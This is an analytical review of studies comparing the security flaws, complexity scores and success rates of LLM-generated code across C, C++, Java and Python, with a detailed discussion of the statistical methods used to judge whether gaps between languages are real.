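C++ did best on two of the raw counts in the table. GPT-4o, the only OpenAI model in the study, had one fewer vulnerability in C++ than in Python, a difference too small to be meaningful. C++ also had the fewest security hotspots, which are places in the code that SonarQube marks for a person to check and that may be harmless. But between 11% and 23% of each model's C++ programs didn't compile at first. Although the researchers repaired small faults such as missing headers, the C++ figures are too low if the scanners couldn't analyse some of the remaining programs.

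Kharma and colleagues conclude that Python and Java produced fewer security findings than C and C++. The combined totals support this (109 against 175), but Java alone had more vulnerabilities than C++. Their breakdown by weakness shows 11 passwords hard-coded in the program text for Java, 11 for Python and none for C or C++, although they say that hard-coded secrets were more common in C and C++.

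That breakdown suggests that SonarQube didn't check every language equally thoroughly. All five models hard-coded a password in at least one Java program and at least one Python program, so it would be surprising if none of them did this in C or C++, given the same tasks. SonarQube also reported 13 cases of path traversal in Java and none in the other three languages, yet Liu and colleagues found this flaw in every C program that ChatGPT wrote for their scenario. The models may have improved since, but a difference in the scanner's rules is a simpler explanation for finding no cases at all.

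Manual review can't correct this kind of imbalance, because the researchers started from the flaws that SonarQube had reported. They could reject a false report of a hard-coded password in Java, but they wouldn't find a password that the tool had missed in C.

Some of the differences do seem to come from the languages' libraries. The most common vulnerability in Java, with 29 of its 69 cases, was RSA encryption with an outdated form of padding, the extra data that a program adds to a message before encrypting it. When asked to encrypt data with RSA, GPT-4o wrote this in Java:

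```java
Cipher encryptCipher = Cipher.getInstance("RSA");
```

The line works, but it doesn't specify the padding, so Java defaults to the older, weaker form. A programmer has to name the safer one to get it. Python had 18 cases of this weakness, C had 12 and C++ had 11. Anyone who writes the shortest Java code that works will make the same mistake, so it doesn't necessarily show that models are worse at Java than people are.

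### Java's low scores in 2026

Most of the recent figures by language come from Veracode, which sells software for finding security flaws. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that generated code is unsafe, and it uses its own scanner to determine which programs pass. Its tests are still useful because it has repeated the same 80 tasks on new models since 2025.

The tasks cover Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, but not C or C++. In each language, the model completes five functions for each of four weaknesses: SQL injection, weak encryption, cross-site scripting and log injection. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker place code in a web page that other people view, and log injection lets an attacker write false entries in a program's records. The prompts describe what each function should do and don't mention security.

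| Security pass rate | Python | C# | JavaScript | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 62% | 58% | 57% | 29% |

These figures are from Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), which covers models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6. The results had changed little by the summer. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) tested 11 newer models, and their average pass rate was 30% for Java and 63% for Python, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. Of the 11, GPT-5.5 had the best overall pass rate, at 68%. The report came out on 28 July, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), so it doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or other models from the autumn.

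The type of weakness made more difference than the language. In the spring, models passed 86% of the tasks on encryption and 82% of those on SQL injection, but only 15% on cross-site scripting and 13% on log injection. A model can often avoid SQL injection by using one well-known form of database command, but to avoid cross-site scripting or log injection, it has to identify text that came from a user and clean it before the program displays or records it.

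The two difficult weaknesses don't fully explain Java's low score. The models passed 29% of the 20 Java tasks. Even if all those passes were on the 10 tasks about SQL injection and encryption, the models would have passed only 58% of those 10, compared with 84% on average across the four languages. Veracode also reported in October 2025 that many models did much worse in Java even on SQL injection.

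Veracode's explanation is that models learned from large amounts of old Java code, written before modern security practices. This is plausible, but the pass rates alone aren't enough to test it, because the Java tasks might be harder to complete safely, or the scanner might recognise fewer of the safe solutions in Java. Comparing the models with Java programmers on the same tasks would help distinguish between these explanations.

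There is a little evidence of this kind for C, from a study by Chong and colleagues that Livshits describes. GPT-4o's C solutions to LeetCode problems had 11.2% more security issues than human ones, and its solutions to other algorithm tasks had 7.1% more. These differences are much smaller than those between languages in any of the studies above. But they are for C alone, so they don't show how models compare with people in Java.

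Small gaps in Veracode's figures, like the one between C# and JavaScript, mean little, because its averages probably cover different groups of models. Each combination of language and weakness has five tasks, so the average over the four languages should equal the average over the four weaknesses. In the spring figures, these averages are 51.5% and 49%, while the overall pass rate in the same update is 55%. Java's gap of nearly 30 points is far too large to be explained by this inconsistency.

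Veracode's accounts of Java's progress don't agree either. In the spring it described Java's pass rate as stubbornly low while other languages improved modestly, but in July it said Java had shown the clearest improvement of any language. Veracode reported a failure rate of more than 70% for Java in the original 2025 test, so the pass rate was below 30%. The later averages of 29% and 30% don't show much improvement, though each round tested different models.

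### Why Java's rank changes

Java came last in Veracode's tests, third of four in the study of 200 tasks, and second of three in the Code Jam study. The simplest reason is that Veracode left out C, which did worse than Java in both of the other studies. The weaknesses that counted against Java were also different each time:

| Study | Java's result | Did better than Java | Did worse | Main cause of Java's flaws |
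|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambati and colleagues | 38% vulnerable | Python | C | integer overflow |
| Kharma and colleagues | 69 vulnerabilities | Python, C++ | C | RSA padding |
| Veracode, summer 2026 | 30% pass rate | Python, C#, JavaScript | not tested | not given by language |

A study that concentrates on memory errors will make Java look good, because Java manages memory for the programmer. Java loses this advantage in a study that concentrates on web applications and encryption. Integer overflow counts against Java in a comparison with Python but not with C, which has the same problem. For someone who writes web services in Java, Veracode's results are therefore more useful than a ranking based mostly on memory errors.

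Python's lead over Java is more consistent, appearing in all three studies. But the share of Python code with vulnerabilities depends just as much on the tasks, at 4% for contest problems and 17% in scenarios designed to elicit flaws. In another study, described by Livshits, Yan and colleagues found that it ranged from 9.8% to 42.1% depending on the model.

### Repairing flaws with a scanner's help

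Much of the gap between C and Python may disappear when ChatGPT gets a scanner's report. Liu and colleagues took up to five vulnerable programs from each of their scenarios and told ChatGPT which weakness each one had, usually with CodeQL's message. With up to five rounds per program, ChatGPT repaired 73 of 80 programs in C (91%) and 70 of 80 in Python (88%).

If ChatGPT had repaired all the vulnerable programs in each scenario at the same rate as the sampled ones, about 4% of its C programs and 3% of its Python programs would still have had the original flaw. The gap would have shrunk from 35 percentage points to between 1 and 2. Most of the C repairs were easy once the problem was identified, because they needed only an extra check. The share-sale program still accepted negative quantities after each of ChatGPT's five attempts to repair it.

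This estimate is optimistic because the researchers checked only whether the original weakness was gone, not whether the repaired programs still worked or had new flaws. Ambati and colleagues scanned the programs that ChatGPT and Bard had rewritten to be secure, and found eight types of weakness in the C programs that hadn't been there before, but no new types in the Java or Python programs.

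## Judging how easy the code is to understand

Researchers usually estimate how hard code is to understand by counting its branches and loops. By that measure, ChatGPT's C programs were the most complex in 2023 and its Python programs the simplest. Human-written code shows much of the same gap between Python and C++, the only two languages with a human baseline. The scores predict how long people take to read code better than they predict whether people understand it.

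### Two ways to count branches

Thomas McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976. It is the number of linearly independent paths through a piece of code, or roughly the number of basic routes that together account for all the others. For a function drawn as a flow chart with *n* boxes and *e* arrows, the formula is:

cyclomatic complexity = *e* − *n* + 2

Tools don't need to draw the chart. They start at 1 for each function and add 1 wherever the code can take another route.

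Cognitive complexity dates from 2017 and comes from Sonar, the company that makes SonarQube. Campbell, in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, gives its three rules. A function gets a point for each break in the top-to-bottom flow and extra points when such breaks are nested, but none for shorthand that condenses several lines into one readable line. PMD's *Index of code metrics*, part of the manual for another analysis tool, gives detailed rules for both measures, including these:

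| Feature of the code | Cyclomatic | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|
| The function itself | 1 | 0 |
| `if` or a loop | 1 | 1, plus 1 for each level of nesting |
| `else` | 0 | 1 |
| `switch`, which picks one of several cases | 1 per case | 1 for the whole structure, plus nesting |
| "and" and "or" in a condition | 1 each | 1 per sequence |
| A function that calls itself | 0 | 1 |

Here is a C function that checks whether a list contains the same number twice, with the points for each line:

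```c
bool has_duplicate(const int *a, int n) {   /* cyclomatic 1, cognitive 0 */
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)             /*            1            1 */
        for (int j = i + 1; j < n; j++)     /*            1            2 */
            if (a[i] == a[j])               /*            1            3 */
                return true;
    return false;
}                                           /* total      4            6 */
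```

The flow chart for this function has ten boxes and twelve arrows, so the formula also gives 4. The cognitive score is higher because the second loop is inside the first and the `if` is inside both.

Campbell compares two functions that each have a cyclomatic complexity of 4. One adds up prime numbers using nested loops, and the other uses a `switch` to turn a number into words such as "a couple". Most programmers would find the second much easier to read. Its cognitive complexity score is 1, while the first function's is 7.

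The counts depend on the tool. By PMD's rules, Campbell's two functions have cyclomatic scores of 5 and 3, because PMD counts a `continue` statement in the first and doesn't count the `default` case in the second. A tool can also use different rules for different languages. According to *Understanding measures and metrics*, Sonar's analyzer adds a point for `default` in C and C++ but not in Java, and a point for `throw` and `catch` in JavaScript but not in Java. A difference of a point or two between languages may therefore come from the counting rules.

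### What the scores leave out

Neither score depends on names or comments. If a programmer renamed `has_duplicate` to `f` and deleted every comment, the function would still score 4 and 6. Length doesn't affect the scores either, unless the extra lines contain branches, so a function with two hundred lines of plain assignments scores 1 and 0.

The scores also take no account of what the reader knows. In Python, the whole duplicate check fits on one line:

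```python
def has_duplicate(a):
    return len(set(a)) < len(a)
```

This version scores 1 and 0. It is easy to read for someone who knows that a Python set keeps only one copy of each value, but puzzling for anyone else. Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* that unfamiliar library functions and misleading names can make simple-looking code hard to understand, while a programmer who recognises a pattern may find complex code easy. *GazePrinter* (2026) points out that both scores also stay the same when a programmer becomes familiar with the code.

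A better program can get a worse score. CodeQL found that many of ChatGPT's LeetCode programs lacked a memory check. Including it would have raised each of those programs' scores by at least one point on both measures, where higher is worse.

### The scores of ChatGPT's programs in 2023

Liu and colleagues measured the complexity of the LeetCode programs that GPT-3.5 wrote in five languages. They used SonarQube and another tool, cccc, and divided the cyclomatic scores into four levels:

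| Target language | Low (1–4) | Moderate (5–7) | High (8–10) | Very high (11 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 21.9% | 33.0% | 20.7% | 24.4% |
| C++ | 34.2% | 37.8% | 14.1% | 13.9% |
| Java | 33.7% | 36.0% | 15.0% | 15.3% |
| Python | 44.5% | 32.1% | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| JavaScript | 32.5% | 34.4% | 16.9% | 16.3% |

ChatGPT's programs were most complex in C and least complex in Python, with C++, Java and JavaScript close together in between. The share of very complex programs was almost three times as high in C as in Python. Harder problems led to more complex programs in every language, and only 37% of the C programs for hard problems had low or moderate complexity.

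The tools gave cognitive scores only for Java, Python and JavaScript:

| Target language | Low (up to 5) | Moderate (6–10) | High (11–20) | Very high (21 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 36.6% | 34.6% | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Python | 42.6% | 29.9% | 20.8% | 6.7% |
| JavaScript | 36.7% | 34.5% | 21.4% | 7.5% |

By the cognitive measure, Python still had the most programs with low complexity, but very complex programs were as common in Python as in Java. By the cyclomatic measure, they were nearly twice as common in Java.

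C and C++ have no cognitive scores, which suggests that the researchers scored them with cccc, a tool designed for those two languages, and used SonarQube for the rest. If so, the gap between C and C++ is more reliable than the gap between C and Python, because C and C++ were scored with the same tool.

The accepted rates don't show how many of the 159 empty functions were in C, but the number of programs in the cyclomatic table suggests a limit. The table covers 676 programs in C, 638 in C++ and 667 in Java, out of 728 problems. Liu and colleagues probably left out the empty functions, since they excluded them when comparing scores across languages. If so, at most 52 were in C, and leaving them out of the accepted rates would still put C about 14 points or more behind C++.

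### Why one problem gets different scores

The most common pattern was low cyclomatic complexity in all five languages, but only 14.3% of the problems fit it. The complexity level differed between languages on 427 problems. The simplest and most complex programs were one level apart on 237 of these, two levels apart on 139, and three levels apart, from low to very high, on 51. Liu and colleagues read the programs and found three causes of these differences.

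One is the built-in libraries. Many algorithms need a min-heap, a structure that always gives access to the smallest value in a collection. Python has one in its standard library, so a program needs only an import and two functions:

```python
import heapq

heapq.heappush(heap, x)           # add x
smallest = heapq.heappop(heap)    # remove and return the smallest value
```

C has no such library, so ChatGPT had to write the heap itself. A compact version looks like this:

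```c
void push(int *heap, int *size, int x) {
    int i = (*size)++;
    while (i > 0 && heap[(i - 1) / 2] > x) {
        heap[i] = heap[(i - 1) / 2];
        i = (i - 1) / 2;
    }
    heap[i] = x;
}

int pop(int *heap, int *size) {
    int top = heap[0], x = heap[--(*size)], i = 0;
    while (2 * i + 1 < *size) {
        int child = 2 * i + 1;
        if (child + 1 < *size && heap[child + 1] < heap[child])
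            child++;
        if (x <= heap[child])
            break;
        heap[i] = heap[child];
        i = child;
    }
    heap[i] = x;
    return top;
}
```

By Sonar's rules for C, `push` has a cyclomatic complexity of 3 and `pop` has 5. SonarQube adds up the scores of all the functions in a file, so the heap alone contributes 8 points. If the rest of the solution scores 3 in both languages, the Python program scores 3 in total, which is low, and the C program scores 11, which is very high.

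The Python program still depends on a heap, but someone else has written and tested it, so the reader doesn't have to check its code. That benefits the user, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT writes clearer Python than C, because a person writing in C would have to write the extra code too. C++ and Java also come with ready-made heaps, while JavaScript doesn't.

ChatGPT also chose different algorithms for the same problem in different languages. In one problem, the task was to determine whether a series of allowed moves can reach a certain point on a grid. ChatGPT solved it with a loop in C, functions that call themselves in C++, Java and Python, and number theory in JavaScript. The code's complexity was high in C, very high in C++, moderate in Java and Python, and low in JavaScript. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there was only one program per language and ChatGPT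 might not choose the same algorithms again.

On another problem, all five programs used the same algorithm, but their complexity ranged from very high in C to low in Python, where ChatGPT wrote the logic most concisely.

In every language, more than half of the failed programs stayed at the same complexity level when ChatGPT corrected them over several rounds. The rest became more complex more often than they became simpler, because ChatGPT added conditions or switched to a more elaborate algorithm.

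### How human solutions compare

For complexity, Liu and colleagues could compare ChatGPT's programs with human ones in two languages, because they had published LeetCode solutions in C++ and Python:

| | Low: C++ | Low: Python | Gap | Very high: C++ | Very high: Python | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 34.2% | 44.5% | 10.3 points | 13.9% | 8.5% | 5.4 points |
| Human programmers | 39.3% | 45.8% | 6.5 points | 14.4% | 12.8% | 1.6 points |

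Both ChatGPT and human programmers wrote low-complexity code more often in Python than in C++. The human gap was about 63% as large as ChatGPT's, so most of the difference between the languages also appears when people write the code. The 3.8-point difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance, with 600 to 700 programs in each group.

The human gap is much smaller for very complex programs, at 1.6 points compared with 5.4 for ChatGPT, mainly because ChatGPT wrote fewer very complex Python programs than people did. On hard problems, 30.7% of the human Python solutions were very complex, compared with 19.8% of ChatGPT's. Some of ChatGPT's Python programs may have been simpler because they were wrong. It failed most of the hard problems, and a program that omits necessary steps will usually have fewer branches.

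The gap between Python and C++ in the share of low-complexity programs also depended on difficulty. On easy problems, it was 21.4 points for ChatGPT and 12.5 for humans. On hard problems, it was almost the same, at 4.7 points for ChatGPT and 4.9 for humans. If ChatGPT had a particular tendency to write complicated C++, that tendency was strongest on easy problems.

Human Python solutions were somewhat simpler than ChatGPT's, with 50.6% having low cognitive complexity compared with 42.6% of ChatGPT's. The researchers had no human solutions in C, so it is unknown whether ChatGPT's 24.4% share of very complex C programs is unusually high for these problems.

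### Whether the scores track understanding

Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, combined data from ten experiments in which people read 427 pieces of code and gave about 24,000 evaluations. They calculated the correlation between the cognitive complexity score and each measure of understanding, where 1 or −1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

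| Measure | Studies | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers about the code | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Readers' ratings of how clear it was | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

People took longer to read code with higher scores and found it less clear, but they answered questions about it almost as accurately. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers make up for the difficulty by spending more time. If that is right, a high score predicts slow code review better than it predicts misunderstanding. But with a correlation of 0.54, the score leaves about 70% of the variation in reading time unexplained.

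These experiments give little basis for comparing languages, because each covered a single language or the closely related pair of C and C++. Five of the ten used Java, two used C or C++, and one each used Scala, C# and JavaScript. None used Python. The experiments can show that a Java method with a score of 10 takes longer to read than one with a score of 2, but not whether a score of 10 means the same in C as in Python.

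Cognitive complexity may not be better than simpler measures. *An empirical evaluation of the "cognitive complexity" measure* (Lavazza and Morasca, 2023) found that it was about as closely related to understandability as traditional measures were, and that adding it to statistical models hardly improved their predictions. *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics* (Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto, 2023), which reports a separate experiment, found that predictions of understandability based on measures of the code were off by about 30% on average.

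How easy code is to understand is hard to judge partly because readers differ. *NRevisit* (Hao, Durães et al., 2025) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 35 programmers as they read short Java programs with neutral variable names. How often a reader's eyes returned to a section of code correlated at more than 0.9 with the mental effort indicated by the brain recordings. These return counts predicted effort better than scores based on the code alone, which are the same for a student and an expert. But someone has to read the code to produce the counts, so they can't replace an automatic score for thousands of programs.

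Rong and colleagues tried perplexity, a measure that does respond to names and unusual code. It is higher when a language model assigns lower probabilities to the code's tokens. On 50 Java methods, its correlation with readers' difficulty was only 0.18, which could be due to chance. They also applied it to 171 changes that programmers had accepted for making code easier to understand. The older version had higher perplexity only 47% of the time, no better than chance.

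### People reading generated code

The most direct test would be to have people read programs that one model wrote for the same tasks in several languages, then answer questions about the code. No such study seems to have been published. In the closest experiment, described in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), Nguyen and colleagues had 50 computer science students predict the output of short functions, ten in Python and ten in JavaScript. The functions came from a multilingual version of HumanEval, and the purpose was to study code deliberately made hard to read.

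Most studies of how people judge generated code have used only one language. For example, *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) used 30 Java programs from ChatGPT. An early study of Copilot, *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022), found that readers rated its code about as readable as human code, although they rated some of its programs lower. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) used automatic readability scores and also found generated and human code broadly comparable. On one set of tasks, the models' code scored higher than the human version in 51% to 65% of cases, depending on the model.

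Users don't necessarily understand readable code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 participants wrote some code themselves and produced other code with a language model. When they rated how well they understood each, 18 gave both the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher, and 3 rated the generated code higher. In interviews, however, all 33 agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own.

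Such ratings may be too generous. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested whether people understood Python statements about what a function's result should be, and found that they judged the statements poorly and were overconfident. If people are more overconfident about code in a language that looks familiar or simple, ratings alone could make that language seem easier to understand than it is.

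### Newer studies of single languages

Two larger studies provide complexity scores for newer models, one in Java and one in Python. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, had five models complete 4,442 Java tasks. The researchers work for Sonar, which sells the tool they used and invented one of the measures. Dividing their totals by the number of tasks gives these averages:

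| Model | Tests passed | Lines of code | Cyclomatic | Cognitive | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 83 | 18.4 | 10.7 | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 65 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 47 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 44 | 8.5 | 4.7 | 7.3% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 27 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 9.9% |

The models that passed more tests also wrote longer and more complex programs. But a high total cyclomatic complexity doesn't always mean the code is hard to understand. Every function adds at least 1 to the total, so dividing a long program into small functions raises it, even though this often makes the program easier to read. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 46,235 functions, which account for more than half of its total of 81,667.

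The Python study is much larger. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, analysed 65,663 programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench. They measured cyclomatic complexity with a tool called Radon, and reported the results separately for programs that passed all the tests. These are the averages for three of the models:

| Correct programs only | Easy | Medium | Hard | Lines of code, hard | Comment lines, hard |
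|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high reasoning) | 5.9 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 36 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 6.1 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 42 | almost none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.7 | 10.5 | 12.9 | 39 | 17 |

Complexity more than doubled from easy to hard problems, mostly because the programs were longer. Complexity per 100 lines was lower on hard problems than on easy ones for all three models. The scores don't reflect comments, which are shown in the last column. DeepSeek's and Gemini's solutions to hard problems were similar in length and fairly close in complexity, but Gemini's typically had 17 lines of comments and DeepSeek's had almost none.

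Some of the averages for other models are hard to interpret. Grok 3 Mini's programs for easy problems had an average complexity of 8.9 when Huang and colleagues included failed programs and 3.8 when they didn't, but the average length was 11 lines both times. Leaving out a few failed programs is unlikely to halve the complexity without changing the length. Radon scores the complexity of functions, and these programs contained fewer than one function on average, so Huang and colleagues may have handled programs without functions differently in the two averages. The models with this large drop mostly used few functions, so a fault in the calculation is more likely than a real difference in the code.

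Whether Java or Python scores higher across the two studies depends on which problems are compared. GPT-4o's average of 10.0 in Java is well above o3's average of 5.9 on easy Python problems but well below o3's 13.5 on hard ones. The Java tasks included translated HumanEval and MBPP exercises, while the Python tasks came from programming contests. The Java averages also include failed programs, and the tools differ, since SonarQube adds up the scores of all the functions in a file while Radon scores each function separately. A fair comparison would need parallel tasks, the same models, one set of counting rules and only correct programs.

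## Separating a language effect from chance and problem difficulty

Even when two languages are tested on the same problems, a gap between them can result from which problems the researchers picked or which programs the model happened to write. The 2023 LeetCode results contain one gap that is clearly more than chance and several that may not be. For the newer problems, the published percentages correspond to 84 of 351 solved in Python, 71 of 352 in Java and 54 of 351 in C.

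### Sampling error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the problems in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The score on the test then estimates the score on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how far such estimates typically miss. For a share *p* of *n* problems:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error for Python is √(0.239 × 0.761 / 351), or 2.3 percentage points. For C it is 1.9 points. The standard error of the gap between the two languages is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two errors, or 3.0 points. The gap is 8.5 points, or 2.9 standard errors. Statisticians call this multiple z. If ChatGPT were equally good in both languages, a z at least this far from zero would occur about four times in a thousand. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when that probability, the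 p-value, is below 5%, which corresponds to a z more than 1.96 from zero.

Python's lead over Java is 3.8 points, with a standard error of 3.1. That gives a z-score of 1.2 and a p-value of about 23%, so chance could easily explain the lead. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from a 2-point lead for Java to a 10-point lead for Python, so the result doesn't show that the two languages are equal. The interval for Python's lead over C runs from about 3 to 14 points.

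These calculations deal only with chance. A test harness that wrongly rejected C programs would also produce a large z.

Liu and colleagues used a different kind of test for their main comparison. It compared by rank the accepted rates for older and newer problems, with five rates in each group, one per language. The p-value was 0.008, the lowest this test can give with groups of that size, because only two of the 252 ways to divide ten numbers into two groups of five completely separate the high numbers from the low ones. The test doesn't account for the 350 or so programs behind each rate, so it greatly understates the evidence that ChatGPT did worse on newer problems. It would also be useless for comparing Python with C, because each language has only two rates.

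### Using the same problems in both languages

The Python and C programs were written for the same problems, but the z of 2.9 is calculated as if the two sets of problems were unrelated. A problem that is easy in one language is usually easy in the other, so much of the luck in choosing problems cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

McNemar's test takes advantage of this by ignoring every problem that had the same outcome in both languages. If the model solved *b* problems only in Python and *c* problems only in C, then:

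z = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

A table of accepted rates is enough to work out *b* − *c*, which is 84 − 54 = 30. It doesn't give *b* + *c*, because it doesn't show how many problems the model solved in both languages. The two extremes are that it solved every problem of the lower-scoring language in Python too, or that it solved none in both:

| | Only in Python | Only in the other language | z |
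|---|---|---|---|
| C, greatest overlap | 30 | 0 | 5.5 |
| C, no overlap | 84 | 54 | 2.6 |
| Java, greatest overlap | 13 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Java, no overlap | 84 | 71 | 1.0 |

Python's lead over C is significant no matter how many problems ChatGPT solved in both languages. Its lead over Java is significant only if ChatGPT solved no more than 43 problems in just one of the two languages. Readers could check this if a study published its results for each problem.

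Comparing results on the same questions, called pairing, can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons between models that had answered the same questions. The formula for unrelated sets of questions typically gave a required number 2.15 times as large as the paired formula did. The same algebra applies to comparing one model's results in two programming languages.

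Pooling the languages creates the opposite problem, because it can make results look more precise than they are. The 2023 study had 3,640 prompts but only 728 different problems, and the five answers to each problem are not independent. Miller shows the effect on MGSM, a set of 250 school math problems that appear in several human languages, for 2,500 questions in all. Treating all 2,500 as independent gave a standard error little more than half the correct size.

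### Points, ratios and odds

Whether C's disadvantage shrank on newer problems depends on how one measures it:

| | Older problems | Newer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Python, accepted | 75.35% | 23.93% |
| C, accepted | 47.24% | 15.38% |
| Difference | 28.1 points | 8.5 points |
| Python's success rate divided by C's | 1.60 | 1.56 |
| C's failure rate divided by Python's | 2.14 | 1.11 |
| Odds ratio | 3.4 | 1.7 |

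The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures. On older problems, the odds were 3.06 for Python and 0.90 for C, and dividing Python's odds by C's gives the odds ratio of 3.4. Unlike the ratio of success rates, the odds ratio leads to the same conclusion whether one counts successes or failures.

C's disadvantage fell by more than two thirds in percentage points and by half as an odds ratio, but hardly changed as a ratio of success rates. Significance tests can't show which measure is right. The drop is larger than chance would explain in percentage points (z of about 4.3) and in odds (z of about 2.7), while there is almost no drop to test in the ratio of success rates.

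Each scale suits a different purpose. The difference in percentage points is how many more working programs a user can expect from a hundred requests. The ratio of success rates is useful for testing the theory that a fixed share of otherwise correct solutions fails in C, for example by not compiling. That share would be about 37% on older problems and 36% on newer ones, which fits the theory well. Regressions usually use odds, partly because a regression on odds can't predict a success rate above 100%.

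The choice also affects the earlier argument about contamination, which used the nearly constant ratio. The falling odds ratio makes it more plausible that exposure to old solutions helped ChatGPT more in Python than in C.

Java and Python swapped places between the older and newer problems, whichever scale is used. Neither language's lead is statistically significant, and neither is the change between the two sets of problems (z of about 1.1), so chance alone could explain the swap.

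### Running the same test again

Liu and colleagues repeated part of their study to see how much ChatGPT's answers varied. They chose nine older and nine newer problems and had it write ten programs for each problem in each language, at the usual temperature of 0.7. In 41 of the 90 combinations of problem and language, some of the ten programs passed and others failed, so a single try could have gone either way. Their detailed results give these totals:

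| Language | Average accepted rate | Solved at least once | Solved all ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 38.9% | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| C++ | 38.3% | 12 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Java | 46.1% | 12 of 18 | 5 of 18 |
| Python | 46.7% | 12 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| JavaScript | 50.0% | 12 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

C is level with C++ here, although it was 13 points behind on the full set of 728 problems. ChatGPT also solved more problems at least once in C than in any other language, partly because of one problem that it solved in half of its C attempts and never in another language. The sample of 18 problems is too small for ten runs to make up for it.

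Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the uncertainty into prediction noise, which comes from the different answers a model gives to the same problem, and data noise, which comes from the choice of problems. Their variances (squared standard errors) add up to the total variance. Averaging over more runs reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise.

Ivanova and colleagues recently ran GPT-OSS-120B ten times per language at each of three temperatures. At medium reasoning, it scored higher in C++ than in Python at all three temperatures, by 1.2, 2.7 and 3.2 points. Single runs varied by about 2 points, so an average of ten should be off by less than 1, and the lead in C++ is probably real for these problems. But the lead amounts to about three problems out of roughly 131, and more runs on the same problems couldn't show whether it would hold on others. The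 ± figures in the published table don't cover that uncertainty either, because they describe the spread between runs.

In the LeetCode comparison, ChatGPT answered each problem in a separate conversation, so chance affected each answer separately, and the standard error across the 351 problems already includes that variation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a small p-value from one run of each system applies to those two runs and can't establish that the methods differ. That argument is too strict for this comparison, but it does apply to anything that affects a whole run at once, such as a faulty server or an unannounced change to the model.

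The repeated runs also give a rough estimate of the number of disagreements between languages, which McNemar's test needs. On the nine newer problems, single tries in Python and Java would be expected to disagree about 18% of the time. Over 351 problems that is about 64 disagreements, which gives a z of 1.6 and is not significant. For Python and C the estimate is 98 disagreements and a z of 3.0. Nine problems is a small sample, but the conclusions match those from the simpler calculation.

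#### Temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation, but the resulting programs may not be typical of what ChatGPT usually writes. When Liu and colleagues did so, all ten programs were identical in 89 of the 90 combinations, and they suggest it as a possible remedy. On LeetCode's problem 70, however, all ten of ChatGPT's C++ programs passed at the usual temperature, while all ten failed to compile at temperature 0.

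Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this reason. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem, temperature 0 may turn that into certain success or certain failure. This removes the variation between runs but increases the variation between problems, which repeated runs cannot reduce. In his example of true-or-false questions, the smallest achievable variance triples.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found differing programs at that setting. One cause is that the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the rounding, and that order depends on what else the server is processing.

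Small differences in a model's output matter more for agents, because each step depends on the ones before. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models in two agent programs on 500 software repairs, ten times for each setting. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the variation was no smaller at temperature 0. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were the same, but then one agent wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code and the other that it would "check" the source. The first looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second looked through the whole folder and fixed the bug. A gap of 2 or 3 points between languages could therefore be due to chance alone if each language was tested in only one agent run.

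### How many problems a three-point gap requires

Researchers can calculate in advance how many problems they need. The usual aim is an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the gap is real. For a gap *d* between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with unrelated problems in each language, the number per language is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *d*²

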